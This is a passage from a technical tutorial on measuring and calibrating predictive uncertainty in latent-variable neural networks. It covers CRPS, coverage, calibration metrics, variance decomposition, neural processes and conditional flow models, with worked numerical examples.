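In the example, the draws lie 3, 2, 1 and 2 away from the outcome, an average of 2. The six pairs of draws differ by 1, 2, 5, 1, 4 and 3, which add up to 16, or 32 with each pair counted twice. Dividing 32 by 2 × 4² gives 1, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. For a point forecast the CRPS is the absolute error, so a forecast of 11 also scores 1, and by this measure the spread did not improve on that forecast.

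That verdict is unfair to the draws. The double sum includes each draw's distance to itself, which is zero, and this dilutes the credit for spread. The fair CRPS divides by 2N(N − 1) instead, so the credit is 32/24 = 1.33 and the score is 0.67. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, explains that the ordinary version rewards overconfident forecasts when the sample is small. Both numbers leave out σ². A bell curve with mean 11 and variance 4.5 scores 0.68, by the formula

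√V · [u(2Φ(u) − 1) + 2φ(u) − 1/√π], with u = (y − m)/√V

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve.

Under the fair version, if every draw but one equals the outcome, the remaining draw can take any value without changing the score. For example, if the outcome is 12, draws of 12, 12, 12 and 1,000 score a perfect 0. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which describes a weather model trained on this kind of score, avoids this by mixing in a little of the ordinary version. The fair CRPS also requires the draws to be independent given x. Values of z drawn separately from the prior satisfy this, but later processing can break it, as the rescaling below shows.

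NLL and CRPS are both proper scores, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Even a perfect forecast can have a large CRPS when the data are noisy. If the true distribution is normal, forecasting it exactly gives an average CRPS of 0.56 standard deviations. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), written for optical pulse measurements, associates reliable uncertainty with a CRPS close to zero, which holds only if the outcomes are nearly predictable.

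The CRPS is also surprisingly tolerant of a wrong width. For bell-shaped errors, a forecast 50% too wide raises the expected CRPS by 5%, and one with no width at all raises it by 41%. Long and colleagues' results follow this pattern closely. They kept the predicted mean fixed, varied the noise around it, and compared forecasts three hours ahead:

| Noise around the prediction | CRPS | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average interval width |
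| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.62 | – | – |
| Same size in every direction | 0.48 | 98.0% | 4.03 |
| Fitted freely | 0.47 | 97.9% | 3.96 |
| Tied to the cell's predicted motion | 0.44 | 89.7% | 2.58 |

The freely fitted intervals were about 50% wider than the best ones, but the CRPS differed by only 0.03, so someone who reads only the CRPS column could easily miss the problem.

### Checking the width over many inputs

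Interval coverage is the fraction of outcomes that fall inside their predicted intervals:

coverage = (1/n) Σ 1{lower limit ≤ yᵢ ≤ upper limit}

Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, should be about 0.9 for 90% intervals, but widening the intervals can raise it. The interval score accounts for this by adding the interval's width to a penalty for misses. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. The interval from 7.5 to 14.5 scores 7 for an outcome of 12 and about 37 for an outcome of 16.

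An average can also hide differences between outputs. *A joint diffusion approach to multi-modal inference in inertial confinement fusion* (2026) describes a model that predicts fusion simulation results, with ten draws for each of 986 test cases. On average, 92.8% of the true values lay within two standard deviations of the predicted mean, but this ranged from 84.7% to 97.4% across outputs. The paper compares the average with the 95.5% expected of a bell curve. With only ten draws to estimate the mean and standard deviation, even a perfect bell-shaped forecast would reach only about 91%, so the average is acceptable but the lowest figure is a concern.

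A calibration error extends coverage to many levels. For levels p₁ to p_K, such as 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%, count the fraction p̂ₖ of outcomes that fall below the forecast's pₖ quantile, and average the gaps:

calibration error = (1/K) Σ |pₖ − p̂ₖ|

The best possible score is zero, but a forecaster that ignores x and always predicts the overall distribution of outcomes would also score zero. The measure does not test whether the forecast is wide for the right inputs.

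The spread-skill ratio compares the average variance of the draws with the average squared error of their mean. Roberts gives it as

√[(N + 1)/(N − 1)] · √[average of v / average of (y − m)²]

where the draws must include the output noise from step 6. The left-hand factor corrects for two effects of a small sample: dividing by N makes v too small, and the mean of a few draws has a sampling error of its own. Without the factor, four perfect draws would give a ratio of 0.77 and look overconfident. Below 1 the spread is too narrow, and above 1 it is too wide.

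Roberts warns that a ratio of 1 is necessary but not sufficient, because errors in different regimes can cancel out. Suppose the error variance is 1 for half of the inputs and 9 for the other half. A model that predicts a variance of 5 for every input has a ratio of 1, although it is too cautious on the first half and overconfident on the second. The ratio also doesn't depend on the shape of the forecast distribution. In the +1/−1 example, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 and the correct two-point forecast both have a ratio of 1. Their CRPS values differ only slightly, at 0.60 for the bell curve and 0.50 for the two-point forecast.

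*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) makes the general point that calibration over a whole test set doesn't establish calibration for individual cases. A partial remedy is to sort the cases into B bins by predicted width and compare width with error inside each bin. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) does this:

ENCE = (1/B) Σ |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

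RMV is the square root of the average predicted variance in a bin, and RMSE is the square root of the average squared error in that bin. ENCE is still not a complete check. The model that predicts a variance of 5 for every input has only one bin, where its RMV equals its RMSE, so it gets a perfect ENCE of zero. The NLL does reveal the error, since its expected value is 0.26 worse than for a model with the correct variances of 1 and 9.

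Wibbeke and colleagues compared such measures on 26 datasets and found that they often contradicted one another, sometimes about whether the same adjustment had improved a model. They warn that researchers could therefore pick the measure that makes a result look best. They recommend ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion, which multiplies the interval width by a steep penalty when coverage falls short. But by their formula, intervals of zero width also get a perfect score on that criterion. It seems safer to settle on a proper score and coverage at several levels before running the model, and to report both for subgroups of inputs.

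### What a shared z adds

Each of these measures applies to one output at a time. Suppose forecasts of electricity demand in ten towns each have an error variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the variance of the total is 10 and its standard deviation is 3.2. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the variance is 100 and the standard deviation is 10. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair raises the standard deviation from 3.2 to 4.4. A power company that needs enough supply for the total has to know how the errors are correlated, which the ten separate forecasts don't show.

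A latent-variable model can represent this dependence because each draw of z affects all ten outputs, as it did all the fur pixels. Summing the outputs within each draw and then taking the variance of the totals gives the right answer, provided that the model has learned the dependence correctly. Summing the variances of the individual outputs instead ignores the dependence. Chaudhry (2026) applies the same reasoning to time in *A semantic belief-state world model for 3D human motion prediction*, arguing that noise added separately to the output at each time step often makes predicted body movements jittery.

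A model can sometimes learn the dependence between outputs without being trained on a score that measures it. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) trained the weather model FGN only on the CRPS at each location, yet the forecasts captured spatial structure across locations. This probably happened because the randomness enters inside the model and affects many locations at once, so the model has little freedom to vary them separately. Whether this works should be tested for each model.

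The energy score can test it. It is the CRPS with distances between whole output vectors in place of distances between numbers:

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Suppose two outputs are always both +1 or both −1. A forecast that draws one sign for both scores 0.71, and one that draws the signs independently scores 0.85, although each output on its own has a CRPS of 0.5 either way. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) reports that the energy score of its weather forecasts kept improving up to 256 samples. Part of such a gain comes from the score, which has the same small-sample bias as the ordinary CRPS. The authors knew of no fair version for several outputs, but for independent draws the same change, dividing by N(N − 1) instead of N², removes the bias.

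No single number summarises the uncertainty of several outputs. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) points out that variance and entropy are well defined for one output, but extending them to many requires choosing how to combine the parts. For instance, the sum of the ten towns' variances is 10 whether or not the errors move together.

Predictions for different inputs can also depend on each other. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that a broad class of decisions requires accurate joint predictions, and that accurate predictions for each input separately aren't enough. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) gives the example of two coins, one fair and one equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The chance of heads on a single toss is ½ for both, but the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the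 fair coin and ½ for the other. In the benchmark's tests, methods that performed similarly on single predictions differed clearly on groups of ten. A standard latent-variable model draws a new z for every input, so it links the outputs for one input but treats its errors on different inputs as independent. An ensemble can represent this dependence between inputs, because a member whose prediction is too high for one input will often be too high for a similar one.

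Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) use "joint" in another sense in their position paper *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*. Their joint distribution covers the input and the output together, given the training data D:

p(x, y|D) = p(x|D) · p(y|x, D)

Every measure above concerns the right-hand factor, which takes the input as given. Aldomà and colleagues argue that this factor can't establish whether x resembles the training data, so a complete account of uncertainty also needs p(x|D). One of their arguments is that disagreement in a classifier ensemble with M members can add at most log M to the entropy of the prediction, which is 1.6 nats for five members however strange the input. The same limit applies to N draws of z, but fifty draws raise it to 3.9 nats, more than the 2.3 nats that ten classes allow. Their other argument is stronger, because extra draws don't help. If every component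 is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input, the spread stays small. They concede that p(x|D) is hard to learn for complex data such as images, and that multiplying the two factors mixes up the reasons for being uncertain.

### S-JEPA, a worked test

S-JEPA, the image model of Giakoumoglou and colleagues, is a good test case because it differs from its deterministic counterpart, I-JEPA, in little more than the latent variable. Both models divide a photograph into 196 square patches, hide up to four blocks of them, and train a predictor to estimate the features of the hidden patches from the visible ones. The target features come from a second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the one that processes the visible patches. For each hidden patch, I-JEPA's predictor receives a placeholder that contains the patch's position and is otherwise the same for every image. S-JEPA's predictor also receives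 the latent variable z, 128 numbers that a small prior network generates from the visible patches. This increases the number of parameters by about 1%.

The randomness didn't harm the features. With the smaller of the two network sizes, a simple classifier trained on them identified 73.5% of test photographs correctly, compared with 72.9% for one trained on I-JEPA's features. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also turned the predicted features back into images and found that the samples differed where they should, about four times as much in ambiguous regions as in regions such as sky or grass.

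The spread for a patch is the variance of each feature over N draws, averaged over all features. For I-JEPA it is zero everywhere. In pictures, S-JEPA's spread is concentrated on animals and objects rather than on the background, but it is only modestly correlated with error. Across the hidden patches of 3,000 images, with eight draws each, the rank correlation between spread and error was 0.33. (A rank correlation is 1 if patches with larger spread always have larger errors, and 0 if there is no relation.) Within single images, the correlation averaged 0.16 and was positive in 76% of them. It averaged 0.08 when the spread was computed with the whole image visible, as in the pictures.

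The gap between 0.33 and 0.16 suggests that much of the signal comes from differences in difficulty between images, rather than between parts of the same image. This fits the design, since the model draws one z for the whole image. Even a perfect spread would not reach a correlation of 1, because a wide distribution sometimes produces an outcome near its mean. But the error here is an average over hundreds of features, which should reduce this effect somewhat.

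The calibration error was 0.180 for S-JEPA and 0.237 for I-JEPA. I-JEPA's score follows almost entirely from the definition of the metric. All quantiles of a point forecast coincide, so if outcomes fall above and below it equally often, half of them lie below every quantile. The average gap between ½ and the 19 levels from 5% to 95% is 0.237. S-JEPA's score is therefore much closer to that of a forecast with no spread than to 0, the score for perfect calibration. If the errors were bell-shaped and the predicted spread were too small by the same factor everywhere, a score of 0.180 would mean that the predicted standard deviation was about a fifth of the correct value.

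Increasing the number of draws from five to fifty barely changed the results on 300 images. The calibration error went from 0.184 to 0.181 and the rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.28. Extra draws give a more precise estimate of the model's spread, but the spread itself is too narrow.

### Rescaling a spread that is too narrow

Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the spread may be too narrow because it leaves out σ², the part of the variance that z doesn't explain. σ² is easy to leave out because a decoder trained on squared error never outputs it. In theory, the weight β on the divergence term fixes σ² at β/2. But they chose β by testing which value gave the best image features, so β/2 is no longer a trustworthy estimate of the noise variance.

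The remedy they use is to multiply every predicted standard deviation by one number τ, which they choose on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in training. Training data would be misleading here because the model's errors on them are usually smaller. For bell-shaped forecasts, the τ that gives the best likelihood has a simple formula:

τ² = average of (y − m)² / v

If three held-out cases have predicted variances of 1, 2 and 4 and squared errors of 4, 6 and 8, the ratios are 4, 3 and 2. Then τ² = 3, and every later variance is multiplied by 3. Giakoumoglou and colleagues fitted τ on 500 images and tested it on 500 others, and the calibration error fell from 0.180 to 0.068. Their rescaled spread gave an NLL of 0.63, compared with 0.98 for a single constant variance around the same mean, so the differences in spread between predictions contain useful information. They did not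 compare it with a variance head, which would have been harder to beat.

If the variances are too small because σ² is missing, the correction should add a constant instead of multiplying by a factor. For example, if the draws for two inputs have variances of 0.1 and 1, and the missing σ² is 1, the correct totals are 1.1 and 2. The formula gives τ² = (11 + 2)/2 = 6.5, so the rescaled variances are 0.65, which is too small, and 6.5, which is more than three times too large. Adding a constant fitted on held-out data would get both right. Fitting a factor and a constant together handles either cause and requires only one more number. Using a factor where a constant was needed may account for some of the 0.068 that remained.

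The choice of repair also affects the spread of totals. Suppose ten outputs share z completely, and each has a variance of 3.5 from z and a missing variance of 1. The standard deviation of their sum is 18.7 before the repair, 19.0 if the missing part is added as independent noise in each output, and 21.2 if the draws are stretched to a variance of 4.5. The right choice depends on whether the leftover errors are correlated across outputs, which can only be determined by examining those errors.

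Roberts found that choosing τ by the fair CRPS can make an ensemble too wide. Stretching the draws around their common mean makes them depend on one another, which violates the condition that makes the score fair. In his idealised case with bell-shaped forecasts, this choice of τ widens an ensemble that was already correct. When the differences between cases are large compared with the noise, his formulas give a widening of about 83% for four draws and 4% for fifty, while choosing τ by the ordinary CRPS leaves the width unchanged.

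Rescaling the predicted spreads by a single positive τ doesn't change their order, whichever score is used to choose τ. S-JEPA's rank correlations are therefore the same after rescaling, and although the spread now has roughly the right size on average, it is still a weak guide to which part of an image the model got wrong.

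## Which kind of uncertainty the spread measures

Correcting the size of a spread doesn't determine which kind of uncertainty it measures. With fixed weights, sampling z shows the distribution of outcomes the network has learned, but not whether that distribution is correct. Suppose one network was trained on four outcomes at some input, three of them +1 and one −1, and another on four million in the same proportion. If both fit their data, both output +1 in 75% of draws, with a variance of 0.75. Yet the four outcomes could easily have come from a 50% chance of +1, since a fair coin gives three heads in four tosses a quarter of the time. The four million outcomes practically rule that out. More draws of z only give a more precise estimate of the 75%.

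Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, make the same argument about diffusion models, which turn random noise into an output in many small steps. The sampler adds fresh noise at each step, but the designer fixes the variance of that noise in advance, so for given weights it can't depend on what the network has learned. To isolate the epistemic part, they hold the noise fixed and calculate how far the finished sample would move if the weights varied within the range that the data allow. On a toy data set with nine clusters on a grid, their score was high for samples that landed in the empty space between clusters, so a simple threshold removed them. An earlier method, whose score mixes in the sampling noise, gave the same samples fairly low uncertainty.

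### Splitting the variance

To measure both kinds of uncertainty, the weights have to vary as well as z. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, use a Bayesian neural network with latent variables. It has a probability distribution over its weights W, and its output is y = f(x, z; W) + ε, where z comes from a fixed bell curve and ε is output noise. The law of total variance then gives

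Var(y|x) = Var_W(E[y|W,x]) + E_W[Var(y|W,x)]

E[y|W,x] is the prediction of the network with weights W, averaged over z and ε. Its variance over W is the epistemic part, which measures how much the average prediction differs between plausible networks. Var(y|W,x) is the variance that z and ε produce within one network, and its average over W is the aleatoric part.

Two equally plausible latent-variable models might give mean predictions of 10 and 14 for the same input. In each model, z contributes a variance of 4 and the output noise a variance of 1, so the aleatoric part is 4 + 1 = 5. The two means each lie 2 away from their average of 12, so the epistemic part is 2² = 4. The total variance is 9, a standard deviation of 3. Either model alone would give a variance of 5, which leaves out the disagreement between them. Pooling the samples of both gives the correct total, but the pooled samples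 alone aren't enough to separate the two parts. A histogram wouldn't help, because the two bell curves are so wide that their sum has a single peak at 12.

The calculation therefore has to keep the samples grouped by network. It draws M sets of weights and N values of z for each, then computes the mean and variance of the outputs within each group. The variance of the M means estimates the epistemic part, and the average of the M variances, plus σ², estimates the aleatoric part. A deep ensemble of latent-variable models can supply the M sets of weights. Small samples distort both parts. With N = 4, each group mean in the example has a sampling error with a variance of 4/4 = 1, which can inflate the epistemic part by up to 1. Two networks are also too few for a reliable figure. If they are only a sample of the plausible ones, as ensemble members are, the unbiased estimate divides by M − 1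 and doubles the epistemic part from 4 to 8.

Depeweg and colleagues also derive a version with entropy:

I(y; W) = H(y|x) − E_W[H(y|W,x)]

H is the entropy of the predicted distribution. The difference is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which is how much we would learn about which weights are right by observing one outcome at x. In the example it is about 0.29 nats, and identifying the right model with certainty would take 0.69 nats. Both versions are still in use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes the variance formula as the regression counterpart of the mutual information used for classifiers.

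### What the split is good for

The entropy version gives a rule for active learning, the problem of choosing which inputs to label next. The most useful input to label is the one with the largest epistemic uncertainty. Choosing by total uncertainty instead uses labels on inputs that are merely noisy.

Depeweg and colleagues tried the rule on three small problems where the noise is not a bell curve of constant width. In one, the outcome was 7 sin(x) + 3|cos(x/2)|ε, so the noise varied with x, and the 750 training inputs clustered around −4, 0 and 4. The epistemic part was large in the gaps between the clusters, but the total did not distinguish the gaps from other regions. In another, the outcome followed 10 sin(x) half the time and 10 cos(x) the other half. The epistemic part rose towards the right, where training inputs became sparser, and the aleatoric part was smallest near x = 0.75,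 where the two curves cross.

The remaining problem, wet-chicken, simulates an agent that moves randomly in a square and jumps back to the start when it crosses the upper edge. The epistemic part was largest in the top right corner, although the training data were sparsest in the bottom right. Near the upper edge an agent may either stay or jump back, and this behaviour takes more data to learn. So the epistemic part measured more than distance from the training data.

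After 150 rounds of choosing new labels, the average test log-likelihoods over five repetitions were as follows.

| Test log-likelihood (higher is better) | Choosing by epistemic part | Choosing by total uncertainty | Gaussian process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uneven noise | −1.79 | −1.92 | −2.09 |
| Two-peaked noise | −2.04 | −2.06 | −2.86 |
| Wet-chicken | 1.18 | 0.57 | −3.22 |

The Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of smooth functions, assumes bell-shaped noise and did badly wherever the distribution of outcomes had two peaks. On the two-peaked problem, separating epistemic uncertainty from the total brought almost no benefit, because both rose towards the right.

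The split also lets a designer choose which risks to avoid. Depeweg and colleagues trained a controller inside a learned model of a machine and penalised risky predicted costs. At each time step the penalty was

√(β² · epistemic variance + γ² · aleatoric variance)

If the model in the example above predicted a cost, β = 1 and γ = 0 would add 2 to the mean cost of 12, β = 0 and γ = 1 would add 2.24, and setting both to 1 would add 3. On a simulator of an industrial plant, a controller trained with no penalty overfitted the learned model and had high costs. Penalising only the epistemic part gave the best trade-off between cost and model error, and penalising noise made the results worse. On a wind turbine simulator, however, the best controllers avoided noise, which makes sense because turbulence is a large part of the cost. A deterministic network with a simpler measure of risk, the distance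 from each predicted state to the nearest training data, gave a worse trade-off on the industrial simulator.

All of this depends on a good approximation to the distribution of the weights. Depeweg and colleagues' method gave splits similar to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling procedure that serves as a gold standard. Variational Bayes, which maximises the same kind of bound used to train a CVAE, gave different splits.

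### When weights and latent variables trade places

There is a deeper difficulty. The training data may not determine how much of the outcome comes from the weights and how much from z. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, show this with a network of one unit. When x + z is positive, the unit outputs W(x + z). For any non-zero constant C, the replacements

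Ŵ = W/C and ẑ = (C − 1)x + Cz

give exactly the same output, because Ŵ(x + ẑ) = (W/C)(Cx + Cz) = W(x + z).

Suppose the true weight is 2 and C = 0.8. The alternative weight is then 2.5, and the alternative latent value is ẑ = −0.2x + 0.8z. For a training example with x = 2 and z = 1, the true model gives 2 × 3 = 6. The alternative has ẑ = 0.4 and also gives 2.5 × 2.4 = 6, because the −0.2x term in ẑ offsets the larger weight. At prediction time z is drawn at random, independently of x, so this offset disappears. For x = 2 the true model then has a mean of about 4 and a latent variance of about 4, while the alternative has a mean of 5 and a latent variance of 6.25. The alternative fits the training data perfectly but gets both the prediction and the aleatoric part wrong.

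More data favour the alternative over the true combination. Let z have a variance of 1 and let the inputs have a mean square of 4. The mean square of ẑ is then 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 = 0.8, smaller than the true value of 1. Smaller values are more probable under the bell curve for z, so the alternative gains 0.1 nats per example on average, or 100 nats over a thousand examples. The prior for the weight counts only once, so it can't make up for that. Yacoby and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the wrong combination almost certainly becomes more probable than the true one as the data set grows, and they extend the result to networks with a hidden layer.

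The theorem concerns the single most probable combination of weights and latent values. Yacoby and colleagues leave open whether the distribution of the weights alone, after averaging over every possible z, has the same bias. They also tested approximate training on Depeweg and colleagues' two-peaked data, starting from several points, including the true weights. In four of five data sets, the model with the highest bound fitted the training data poorly and put probability where there were no data. The cause is the same as in the +1/−1 example, where the right posterior for z is half a bell curve. A whole bell curve approximates it badly, so the bound underrates the right function.

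Both symptoms are easy to check, because in this model z should be independent of x, and the inferred values of z, taken together, should follow the prior. To enforce these conditions, Yacoby and colleagues start the weights from an ordinary network trained on the same data, with the mean of every z at zero, so that the weights fit as much of the data as they can before z contributes. They then add two penalties to the loss, for dependence between x and z and for the distance between the collected z values and the prior.

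Test log-likelihood improved over ordinary variational training on all five synthetic and all six real data sets. On ratings of red wine it rose from −1.71 to −0.85, but on some other sets the improvement was smaller than the variation between data splits. Most of the benefit on the synthetic problems came from the starting point, and the penalties improved results further on only one of them, where the noise was skewed. A Bayesian network without z did better on one real data set, but its 95% intervals there covered only about 80% of the outcomes, against 94% for the remedy. Yacoby and colleagues warn that their objective is hard to optimise, and don't present it as ready for safety-critical use.

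For a CVAE with an input-dependent prior, the appropriate test is whether the posteriors for similar inputs average to the prior that the network outputs for them. Testing whether z is independent of x is the wrong check, because z may depend on x by design.

### A latent variable that stands for an unknown function

In all these models z changes from one example to the next, so it represents noise. If z instead represents something fixed but unknown, sampling it measures a lack of knowledge. *Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) builds a model on this idea and trains it on many small data sets, each from a different function. An encoder turns each observed input-output pair into a vector, averages the vectors, and computes a mean and a width for z. The decoder predicts the output at any new input from that input and z, so a single draw of z fixes the whole curve. The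 training bound is that of a CVAE, with a function's observed points in place of x and its remaining points in place of y.

A simpler version of the same problem has an exact solution. Let every task be a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and let z be that probability. The law of total variance applies with z in the place of W. For one more toss, counted as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, it gives:

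| Tosses seen so far | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 8, of which 4 heads | 0.227 | 0.023 | 0.25 |
| 98, of which 49 heads | 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

The spread of z reflects how well the model has learned the coin's bias and shrinks as tosses accumulate, whereas the spread of single tosses carries no information about this because its total stays the same.

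Trained neural processes behave in this way. In Garnelo and colleagues' plots, curves sampled after one observation differ widely away from that point, then draw together around the true curve after 10 and 100 observations. In *Uncertainty in Neural Processes*, Naderiparizi, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested image completion, where the unknown function assigns a colour to each pixel position. The entropy of z fell as the model was given more pixels, and it kept falling beyond 200 pixels, more than any training example had supplied. The architecture does not guarantee this. They found that a classifier could recover the number of observed pixels from the encoder's pooled vector, so the network had evidently learned to encode it. The entropy also depended on which pixels were observed, falling much faster when the most informative pixels were chosen than when pixels were chosen at random.

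Sampling z in a neural process captures only uncertainty about which function in the learned family applies. It does not capture uncertainty about whether that family suits the new task, because that is uncertainty about the weights, which are fixed. For example, if the coins in training were all nearly fair, the model will be sure that a new coin is nearly fair before it sees a single toss.

### A path around the latent variable

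Many neural processes also have a deterministic path that carries information about the observations to the decoder, bypassing z. In a well-known version with attention, this path makes images sharper when many pixels are observed. Garnelo and colleagues wrote of an earlier design that with such connections "the role of the global latent variable is not clear".

Naderiparizi and colleagues found that if the decoder also predicts its own output variance, models with a deterministic path tend to end up with a large output variance and a z that hardly varies. These models were poorly calibrated, and their samples looked alike. The likely mechanism resembles posterior collapse, because the decoder relies on the deterministic path and treats its remaining errors as output noise. If a few observed pixels fit both a 3 and an 8, no sample from such a model is a whole 3 or a whole 8, and the split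 counts the model's ignorance as noise.

This evidence is mostly visual, from sampled faces and digits, and Naderiparizi and colleagues call measuring calibration for such images an open problem. Their log-likelihoods on handwritten digits agree with the visual evidence, at 0.55 per pixel for the attention model and 0.96 for the plain neural process. But they fixed the attention model's output variance, to be fair to it, while the plain model learned its variance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the path.

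A recent case from neuroscience suggests that the usual remedies for collapse may not be enough. *A discrete generative model of neuronal spiking activity on microelectrode arrays* (2026) includes a CVAE that fills in a missing region of a recording. It had an input-dependent prior, a divergence term that was introduced gradually and weighted at only 0.05, and a minimum information allowance. The latent variable still collapsed, because skip connections, which carry information directly from the encoder to the decoder, already supplied most of the available information about the region. In the tests, the CVAE behaved like a deterministic network. The paper's interpretation is that the latent had little to add in this task, and that forcing the model to use it would not have made it informative.

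Newer designs still keep both paths. *Dimension Agnostic Neural Processes* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a deterministic Transformer model, adds a latent path that sees only the observed points, and joins the outputs of both before the decoder. On four regression tasks with synthetic functions, its log-likelihood on new points was 0.008 to 0.017 higher than the deterministic model's. On photographs of faces, the log-likelihood rose from 1.63 to 2.03, though another latent-variable model reached 2.29. The latent path may not be responsible for these gains, because the new model also processes its inputs differently. The log-likelihood also doesn't measure how much of the variance comes from z.

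*Neural Operator Processes for Probabilistic Operator Learning under Partial Observations* (2026) uses both a latent variable z and an output variance in a model that predicts whole fields from partial observations. The latent variable represents uncertainty about the task as a whole, and the output variance represents local uncertainty. The model feeds z in only at the start of the decoder, because feeding it into every layer made predictions less stable. A sensible check for any model with both is to compute the variance of the decoder's mean over draws of z. It should be a large share of the total variance when there are few observations and shrink as more arrive.

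### When underfitting looks like noise

So far, the spread has reflected ignorance only when z or the weights were meant to represent it. *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (Sharma, Shetty and colleagues, October 2026) complicates this. The paper comes from a different group than the theorem about random biases. It studies models that draw a random starting value, which plays the role of z, and move it step by step to a finished output. A network with fixed weights computes the velocity of this movement from the current value, the time and the input c. Where the network has not learned the fine detail of the data, the samples spread out more than the true outcomes do.

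Their example has outcomes sin(10c) + sin(75c) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, for c between 0 and 1. Networks learn slow variation before fast variation, so a network whose training stops early captures only the slow wave. An ordinary squared-error network in this state outputs roughly sin(10c), and its output doesn't show that the fast wave is missing. A conditional flow in the same state has roughly the same mean but a wide spread around it. The fast wave has an average square of ½, so smoothing it away adds about 0.5 to the true variance of 0.01 and raises the standard deviation from 0.1 to about 0.71.

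The explanation is that a smoothed velocity field blends neighbouring inputs. In an idealised model of the training, Sharma, Shetty and colleagues show that the samples at c follow a mixture of the true distributions at nearby inputs. Each sample is in effect an outcome that belongs to some neighbour of c. Its variance is the average noise in the neighbourhood plus the variance of the true mean across it. They then prove that, averaged over all inputs,

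learned variance ≥ true variance + squared bias

where the bias is the error of the learned mean. If the fast wave vanishes completely, the average squared bias is 0.5 and the two sides are equal, at 0.51. If smoothing only halves the wave, the average squared bias is 0.125, but the extra variance is 0.375, three times as much.

The inequality holds only on average, so the spread at a particular input may be too small for the error there. The theory also assumes that the amount of blending doesn't depend on the current value or the time, an assumption that is least accurate near the end of the flow, when the noise is low. The experiments support the theory reasonably well. The learned variance fell as the smoothing decreased, whether the smoothing came from early stopping, an explicit penalty on rapid changes in c, or a classical kernel method. Across all the functions and smoothing levels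 tested, the correlation between extra variance and squared bias was 0.85.

Sharma, Shetty and colleagues compared the flow with a variance head, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and a Bayesian neural network, choosing versions whose means had similar errors. The other four methods can also widen their predictions when they underfit, but they centred the extra spread on the smoothed mean. The flow placed much of its probability near the top and bottom of the missing wave, where most of a wave's values lie. Its 75%, 90% and 95% intervals contained close to those percentages of outcomes, while the other methods' intervals deviated significantly from them.

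The variance alone can't explain this difference. A Gaussian centred on sin(10c) with the correct variance of 0.51 would have 90% intervals that contain over 99% of outcomes, and 75% intervals that contain only a little over 60%. The flow does better because it mixes neighbouring outcomes, and that mixture has the same shape as the distribution of outcomes in the neighbourhood. None of the other four methods samples a latent variable. The comparison did not test a CVAE, which might well do the same as the flow, since its z also learns to account for whatever the decoder can't predict from the input.

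The effect also appeared in predicting the returns of simulated robots, the response of cells to genetic or chemical changes, and the actions of a robot that imitates demonstrations. Coverage on held-out data stayed near or above the stated level until the model began to overfit, then dropped. Coverage on the training data stayed high throughout, so the problem was visible only on held-out data. On tasks with a single output number, predictions with a larger spread also tended to have a larger error.

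On data similar to the training set, the spread can track what the network has not learned, even with fixed weights. Here, the network has not learned to distinguish some nearby inputs, and the different training outcomes at those inputs produce the spread. The spread is not guaranteed to track what the network has not learned when an input has no training data nearby, so that case needs a separate test.

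A variance of 0.51 also looks the same whether it comes from a missing wave or from real noise. The law of total variance may not help, because its epistemic part includes only the disagreement between networks. Five flows stopped equally early in training would probably all miss the fast wave and predict the same mean, sin(10c). Nearly all of the 0.51 would then be classed as aleatoric, although better training would remove 0.50 of it. Repeated measurements at one value of c would reveal the error, since their variance would be close to 0.01. If measurements cannot be repeated, the next best test is to train further or on more data. If the spread then shrinks while coverage on held-out data holds up, the variance that disappeared was not noise.

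## Testing with noisy data and corrupted inputs

Repeated measurements can show whether a model's predicted spread reflects real noise, but most data sets contain only one outcome per input. Testers can instead add noise of a known size, so that they know the correct spread in advance.

How a model should respond to noise depends on whether the noise affects the training targets, the inputs in both training and testing, or the inputs only after training. Researchers often report all three cases as "robustness to noise". A latent-variable model can learn noise in its training targets or inputs, but corruption that begins after training is a change of distribution, and the training data contain no information about it.

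In a small example that covers all of these cases, a hidden quantity h has mean 0 and variance 1, the outcome is y = 2h, and the input x is a sensor's reading of h.

### Noise in the targets

Suppose the sensor is perfect, so x = h, but the recorded outcomes have random errors with a variance of 0.25. The model should predict a mean of 2x and a total variance of 0.25, however many examples it trains on. If the errors are larger for some inputs, the predicted variance should be larger there too. A variance head can do this as well as z can, so the test doesn't favour either one.

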